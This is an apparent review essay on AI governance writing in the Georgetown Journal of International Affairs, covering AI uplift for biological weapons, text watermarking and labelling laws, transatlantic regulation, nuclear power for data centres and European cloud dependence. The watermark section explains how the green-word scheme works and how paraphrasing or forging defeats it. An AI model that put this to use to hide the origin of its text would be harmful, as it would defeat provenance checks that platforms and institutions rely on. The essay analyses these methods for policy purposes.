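The journal's most detailed essay on AI and weapons is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026). Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, disputes a prediction made about each new technique since the 1980s, from DNA synthesis to AI, that it will let untrained people make biological weapons. She argues that access to technology was rarely the main obstacle in past weapons programmes, which struggled more to build up skill and coordinate the parts of a large project.

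Her argument depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that comes from practice and that nobody can fully write down in a protocol. For example, the Soviet Union sent an anthrax weapon designed at a Russian institute to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff there had extensive instructions and samples, but they needed five years to produce the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the original institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site seems to have taken three of the five years.

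Some tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not know which of their habits make an experiment succeed. A team has knowledge that no single member holds, and most of it disappears when the team breaks up. Organisations also differ in how well they let people learn from one another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that secret programmes tend to be bad at this because they are organised to avoid detection. An AI model that gives out laboratory tips supplies only the part of this knowledge that someone could write down, and a beginner can't tell when the tips are wrong.

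She also objects that most assessments cover only the first stage, whether AI could help a lone actor or small group design a dangerous agent. Turning an agent into a weapon involves several later stages that need different skills, and both the American and the Soviet programmes had agents that failed partway through.

The Soviet case is good evidence that documents were not enough, even for the staff of a state weapons plant. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the plant's problem eased when people arrived who could answer questions and correct mistakes, and a chatbot does a little of that. A terrorist group might also settle for much less than the Soviet army wanted. Some researchers have measured how much a chatbot helps.

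### What the laboratory trials found

Researchers call the effect "uplift", which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines as the increase in a person's capability beyond what other public tools, such as an internet search, would allow. Test scores had suggested it might be large. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

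The largest public trial in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less benefit from AI. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks without a teacher. One group had the internet, and the other also had the best models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

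The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly lowered the chance or more than doubled it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense because people learning a manual skill would want to watch someone do it.

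AI made a much bigger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would predict roughly this contrast between the two trials.

The first trial supports her argument less than it seems to. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. This fits her warning that beginners can't spot errors, but it also means that missing hand skills were not the only barrier. Incorrect advice was another, and that barrier is shrinking because the models of 2026 are more accurate, so the same trial might come out differently today.

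In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) dispute the general argument of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's essay, which appeared two months earlier. The three scientists, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, contend that the simplest form of misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a beginner's inexperience is a poor safeguard. The two sides disagree partly because they have different weapons in mind. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws mostly on ambitious state programmes, where her evidence is strong, but she has less evidence for extending her conclusions to small groups.

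Trained people may be a bigger worry than novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with university training in biology may benefit more from AI because they ask better questions and can check the answers, while specialists mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concedes that AI may help experts diagnose problems, though they would still have to test the advice in the laboratory. The trials above tested novices, so they provide little evidence about trained users. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five real cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude model for worrying research.

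Automation could change the argument more than better chatbots would. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that AI connected to automated laboratories may let untrusted users bypass the need for hands-on skill, because the laboratory would supply that skill to paying customers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not discuss this possibility. Automated laboratories would not solve the later stages of a weapons programme, and they can screen orders, which gives governments an obvious place to intervene.

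### The developers' own assessments and her policy advice

AI companies' risk assessments have some of the faults that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticizes. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection describes a small trial that tested whether its model helped novices more with a weapon plan than the Chinese model Kimi K3 did. Participants only wrote plans. Reflection acknowledges that the trial does not capture tacit knowledge, laboratory skill or access to materials, and that the result is not statistically significant. It says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

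The choice of comparison is a separate problem. Comparing a new model with an existing one shows how much risk its release adds, which helps a company decide whether to release it. But if each developer compares its model with the last one, every increase can look small while the total help available keeps growing. A comparison with people who have no AI would show the total increase.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends focusing on disrupting weapons programmes. Export controls force a secret programme to buy from scattered suppliers whose equipment may be incompatible, which causes delays and exposes gaps in skill. She wants more help for countries with weak controls, and on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Inspections could disrupt a programme even when inspectors find nothing, because the Iraqi and Soviet programmes and the Japanese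 cult Aum Shinrikyo responded to the threat of discovery by stopping work, moving equipment or destroying material.

This advice is better suited to monitoring states and large organisations than a few trained people in an ordinary laboratory, who might never import anything unusual or appear on an inspector's list. Inspections are also politically difficult, as the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001 and the convention's members have not agreed on one since.

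Her last recommendation is that governments gather evidence before they regulate AI. She proposes that bodies such as the National Academies of Sciences observe what scientists can do with AI in practice. Such studies would be valuable, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026, and the analysis of why the models had failed came out in November 2026, when better models were already in use. A government that waits for results like these will always be judging outdated models. Precautions that impose little burden, such as screening orders at automated laboratories or requiring developers to run trials with trained users, seem justified before the evidence is complete. A severe restriction on ordinary biological research would need much better evidence than anyone has yet produced.

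## Essays on AI regulation and on dependence on technology companies

### Hidden marks in AI-written text

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's advice to gather evidence before regulating AI is similar to that of an earlier GJIA essay by Peter Henderson. *Should the United States or the European Union Follow China’s Lead* (2023) asked American and European lawmakers to be careful about requiring AI companies to watermark text. China had recently made labels and watermarks compulsory, and an American senator had supported watermarks in a hearing. Henderson was then working on a law degree and a computer science doctorate at Stanford.

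A watermark in an image can be a slight change to every seventh pixel, which software detects and people don't notice. Text has much less room for invisible changes, because a different word often means something different. The method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, one of those Henderson cites, works on the choice of words while the model is writing:

1. Before each new word, the software combines the previous word with a secret key and uses the result to sort the vocabulary into two random halves, called green and red.
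2. It slightly raises the scores of the green words, so the model picks them more often wherever several words would do.
3. A detector with the same key goes through the finished text, repeats the sorting at each word and counts the green ones.

Suppose the model has written "the road was" and assigns "wet" and "damp" about equal probability. If the key makes "damp" green after "was", the model will probably write "damp". After "the capital of France is", "Paris" is so much more likely than any other word that the nudge changes nothing. Text with little freedom of wording therefore carries a weak mark.

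When a person writes without the key, about half the words come out green by chance. A 200-word passage should have around 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the detector counts 140, a human author is a very poor explanation, because chance would produce that many in fewer than one in a hundred million passages. A 20-word post with 14 green words, the same share, is weak evidence, because chance produces at least that many in about one in seventeen posts.

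Henderson's first reason for caution is that the mark is easy to damage. Sadasivan and colleagues, whom he cites, made detection less accurate by running marked text through freely available paraphrasing software. Paraphrasing weakens the mark because each new word has its own colour and can change the colour of the word after it. If only 50 of the 200 words still carry the original nudge, the count falls to around 110, which human writing reaches about one time in eleven. A university that treated 110 as proof would accuse about 900 of every 10,000 students who had written their own passages.

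False accusations are a large part of Henderson's case, because a student may have fewer protections in a university's disciplinary process than a defendant has in court. But some of his evidence, the misjudged essays by non-native English speakers, comes from detectors that guess from style and don't look for a watermark. The makers of a watermark detector can at least estimate its error rate on human text in advance. A careful university could insist on 140 green words, though it would then miss most paraphrased text.

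An opponent who has worked out which words a company's model tends to use could also fake the mark by writing propaganda with those words, then accuse the company of interfering in an election.

Chinese law also forbids removing a watermark. Henderson doubts that anyone could reliably prove that a watermark had been removed from text, and he thinks the First Amendment would probably defeat such a ban in the United States. Visible labels don't solve the detection problem, since a website often needs to run a detector to tell whether a user's post came from AI.

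He would accept a more limited law requiring AI companies to watermark their output and social media companies to publish estimates of how much watermarked content they carry, corrected for detection errors. That seems a sensible use of an unreliable tool, because an error rate too high for judging one student can be tolerable in a statistic.

### Three labelling laws

China announced more detailed labelling rules in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September. According to GZERO Media's *Beijing calls for labeling of generative AI*, companies must either disclose openly that AI produced the content or record this in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. Metadata is of some use for photographs and videos but does little for text, because copying a paragraph into a message leaves the metadata behind.

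The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, audio, images and video in a form that machines can detect. The marks have to be reliable only as far as is technically feasible, and the Act exempts AI tools that help with standard editing. The Act set August 2026 as the requirement's starting date, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed giving products already on the market more time. There is little experience yet from which to judge the rule.

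California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI companies to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. The act does not cover text. The US Congress considered an AI Labeling Act, but the bill had stalled by March 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024).

Henderson's caution about text has held up well. California's law avoids the problem he described, and the EU's qualification about feasibility allows for much of it. The exemption for editing also partly answers Bologa's objection in *AI’s Rubberstamp* that a watermark cannot distinguish a student who had AI write an essay from one who wrote it and asked AI to improve the English. The answer is only partial because a heavy edit and a rewrite can look much the same.

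Images may be less of an exception than Henderson suggested. Two months after his essay, researchers at Carnegie Mellon described a way to destroy an invisible image watermark by adding noise and then reconstructing the image, according to GZERO Media's *Can watermarks stop AI deception?*. Image watermarks still work when people don't try to remove them, and most people probably don't.

An opinion article in The Hill takes the opposite view on text. It proposes that the United States create a standard signature, then persuade the EU and China to adopt it. It argues that disinformation campaigns use too many chatbots for their operators to modify the output. This underrates automation, since a second program can paraphrase text about as fast as the first one writes it. A propagandist can also download an open model and turn off its watermark. A common standard would mostly help honest companies,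 which now face several sets of rules. The Regulatory Review's *To Prompt a Butterfly. On the Traceability of AI-Generated Creations* (2025) argues that this lack of coordination is a deeper obstacle than the technical flaws.

### American and European policy since 2021

In July 2021, two years before Henderson, the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs published *Now is the Time for Transatlantic Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, which makes the case for coordination. The essay disputes the common assumption that the EU is the world's technology watchdog and the United States is "an unruly digital Wild West".

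Bradford (2020) had given a confident version of that picture, in which Europe's approach was the global "gold standard" and American "techno-libertarianism" had failed. That picture was premature as a description of AI law in July 2021, because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act only that April and the Act did not enter into force until August 2024. CSIS's *AI Regulation*, written when the proposal was new, also urged Europe and the United States to work together on an alternative to China's authoritarian model.

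The essay's timing was good. The United States and the EU had announced a Trade and Technology Council in June 2021, and it first met that September in Pittsburgh, with ten working groups. The German Marshall Fund's *TTC in Context* lists AI standards among the council's subjects. By November 2024 the council had produced a shared list of AI terms and a joint roadmap on managing risk, according to the German Marshall Fund (2024). Both sides had endorsed a G7 code of conduct, and the EU's AI Office had begun talks with the US AI Safety Institute. These steps were useful preparation for compatible rules, but none was binding.

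The politics have since turned against cooperation. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name in 2025. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that wants European technology laws enforced quickly, accuses Trump in *Why Europe’s new tech laws have the world on edge* (2025) of trying to discredit those laws through misinformation and political pressure. By contrast, Jamison (2025) argues in *Europe’s Tech Strategy* that the EU's regulation is sweeping and often contradictory, and that Europe is trying to control digital companies because it can't compete with them. Both are campaigning pieces, but they agree that European technology law has become a source of conflict with America.

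"Watchdog" and "Wild West" are still poor descriptions of Europe and the United States in 2026. Europe has the broader law, but the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi counted 270 regulators active in its digital networks, which makes consistent enforcement difficult. In the United States, California and other states have passed AI laws. Congress has not matched them, and three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were still only proposals in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). An agreement between Washington and Brussels would therefore leave out some of the American rules that companies must follow.

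### Nuclear power for data centres

GJIA's two recent essays on AI infrastructure give governments more specific advice. In *AI’s Energy Demands and Nuclear’s Uncertain Future* (2025), Allison Macfarlane advises them to be slow to spend public money on nuclear power for AI. Macfarlane chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission from 2012 to 2014 and now directs the school of public policy at the University of British Columbia.

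Macfarlane distinguishes two kinds of deal that technology companies made in late 2024. Microsoft agreed to buy power from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor closed in 2019, and its owner plans to restart it by 2028 for $1.6 billion. Amazon and Google backed small modular reactors, which produce less than 300 megawatts each and which their designers hope to build largely in factories. Google and the company Kairos aim for 500 megawatts by 2035 under their agreement. No small modular reactor was operating in the United States or Europe when she wrote.

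Macfarlane's main objection to small reactors is cost. One large reactor is cheaper to build than many small ones with the same total output, and designers' decisions to enlarge their small reactors support her argument. NuScale went from a 50-megawatt design to 77 megawatts, and Oklo from 1 megawatt to 15, with 75 under consideration. Factory production does not guarantee savings either. Westinghouse designed its large AP1000 reactor for modular assembly, yet the two built at Vogtle in Georgia cost over $35 billion, compared with an estimate of $14 billion, and took more than a decade. She expects it will be at least another twenty years before small reactors can supply significant amounts of electricity.

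Later evidence mostly supports her on timing. Pendleton, in *Nuclear Won't Save the AI Buildout*, adds up all the nuclear deals that the big technology companies had announced by mid-2026. If every deal succeeds, they will supply about 13 gigawatts by the mid-2030s, or just over 100 terawatt-hours a year. He estimates that data centres could then need more than 550 terawatt-hours a year, presumably in the United States alone, so the deals would cover less than a fifth. As the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, some of this power comes from plants already running, and buying it adds nothing to the total supply. Several American test reactors are now under construction, but Fierce Network's *In focus* identifies fuel availability as the biggest hurdle to a wider rollout.

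Macfarlane's doubts about growth in electricity demand now look weaker. She suggested that more efficient chips and models might hold demand down, citing reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek used ten to forty times less energy than its rivals. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The International Energy Agency now projects 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Efficiency may not reduce the total if cheaper computing leads people to use more of it. But the agency also sees delays in connecting data centres to the grid as a limit on growth, and Macfarlane had argued that grid connections were a bigger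 problem in the United States than generation.

Macfarlane recommends that governments invest in wind, solar, geothermal power and storage in the meantime, and that countries without nuclear power first work out its full costs. A Google manager told UN News (2026) that wind and solar alone cannot provide clean electricity around the clock. This doesn't fully address Macfarlane's recommendation, which includes geothermal power and storage, but it explains why the companies keep signing nuclear deals.

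CSIS's *AI Makes Nuclear Viable, Not Yet Inevitable* disagrees more directly. It recommends that the federal government aim for five to ten decisions within two to three years to build new reactors, starting with the AP1000 because builders have already learned from Vogtle. It cites a study in which the next AP1000 could cost 25 percent less, though a pair at that price would still cost about $26 billion, nearly twice Vogtle's original estimate.

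Macfarlane might object even to cheaper reactors. The United States has no long-term plan for its nuclear waste, and she has called it "irresponsible" to build more reactors before solving that problem, according to UBC School of Public Policy and Global Affairs' *Nuclear Energy and Power-Hungry AI*.

### European border control on American clouds

Chung sees the owner's ability to cut off a customer as an advantage of renting computing power to China. European governments are customers of American cloud companies, and Stefka Schmid's *A Tool for Security?* (2026) argues that they should reduce their dependence on these companies. Schmid, a researcher at Aalto University in Finland, uses the EU's border agency, Frontex, as her case. Frontex manages forced returns and screens migrants with Microsoft-based systems on Microsoft's Azure cloud. AI is secondary in the essay, which discusses it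 as something that border agencies increasingly plan to run on such clouds.

Frontex had moved two-thirds of its users to Microsoft 365 by early February 2021. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, later reprimanded the agency for moving to Microsoft and Amazon clouds without a proper assessment. Frontex had to carry out the assessment but could keep using Microsoft products.

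Schmid's main legal concern is the CLOUD Act, an American law that can oblige US companies to give American authorities data stored in Europe. Microsoft, Amazon and others sell "sovereign" clouds that keep data almost entirely in the EU, but the companies remain subject to the Act. Schmid doesn't mention that the authorities need a warrant or similar legal order, which a company can contest. Her concern still holds, because American courts can give orders to an American company wherever its servers are.

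Schmid asks EU policymakers to measure their dependence, develop European clouds for security purposes and support open-source software. She asks security professionals and applied researchers to design each system for its particular setting, because an error in coastal border control can do more immediate harm than one in cargo screening. She accepts that European services may cost more and that companies will need incentives to switch, but she does not estimate the cost.

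A European cloud would reduce American legal power over the data. Frontex was also reprimanded for failing to limit the data it processed, and changing providers would do much less to fix that, because the agency would still hold any excess data about migrants. Schmid raises both problems, but most of her remedies address ownership. Encryption could limit foreign access if Frontex alone held the keys, but cloud software usually has to decrypt data to analyse it.

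EU policy has alternated between prioritizing control and limiting cost. In 2021 France proposed a certification scheme that would have kept non-European companies out of the most sensitive cloud work, but the EU then moved to a more flexible approach. In January 2026 the Commission proposed phasing out foreign providers in critical uses, which is close to what Schmid wants.

### Governance subjects that are hard to find in the journal

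GJIA seems to have given little attention to some major questions of AI governance. None of its ten essays mainly about AI appears to focus on the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, or on the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Humble's discussion of a weapons treaty comes closest to covering the UN's work.

The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' technology coverage mainly describes poorer countries as places where governments buy or receive technology. Jili writes about African purchases of surveillance systems, and the newest Science & Technology article listed in June 2026 was on telehealth in Africa after the closure of the American aid agency USAID. None of the essays discussed here considers at length how much say these countries should have in writing AI rules.

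There is also no obvious GJIA essay on loss of control, the possibility that advanced AI systems will act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and that nobody will be able to stop them. Kallenborn and Humble discuss a narrower problem, weapons that make mistakes or select their own targets. An older article on any of these subjects may well exist. The journal had 245 articles under its "Regimes & Governance" tag in September 2026, and the ten newest, none of which was about AI, went back only to March.
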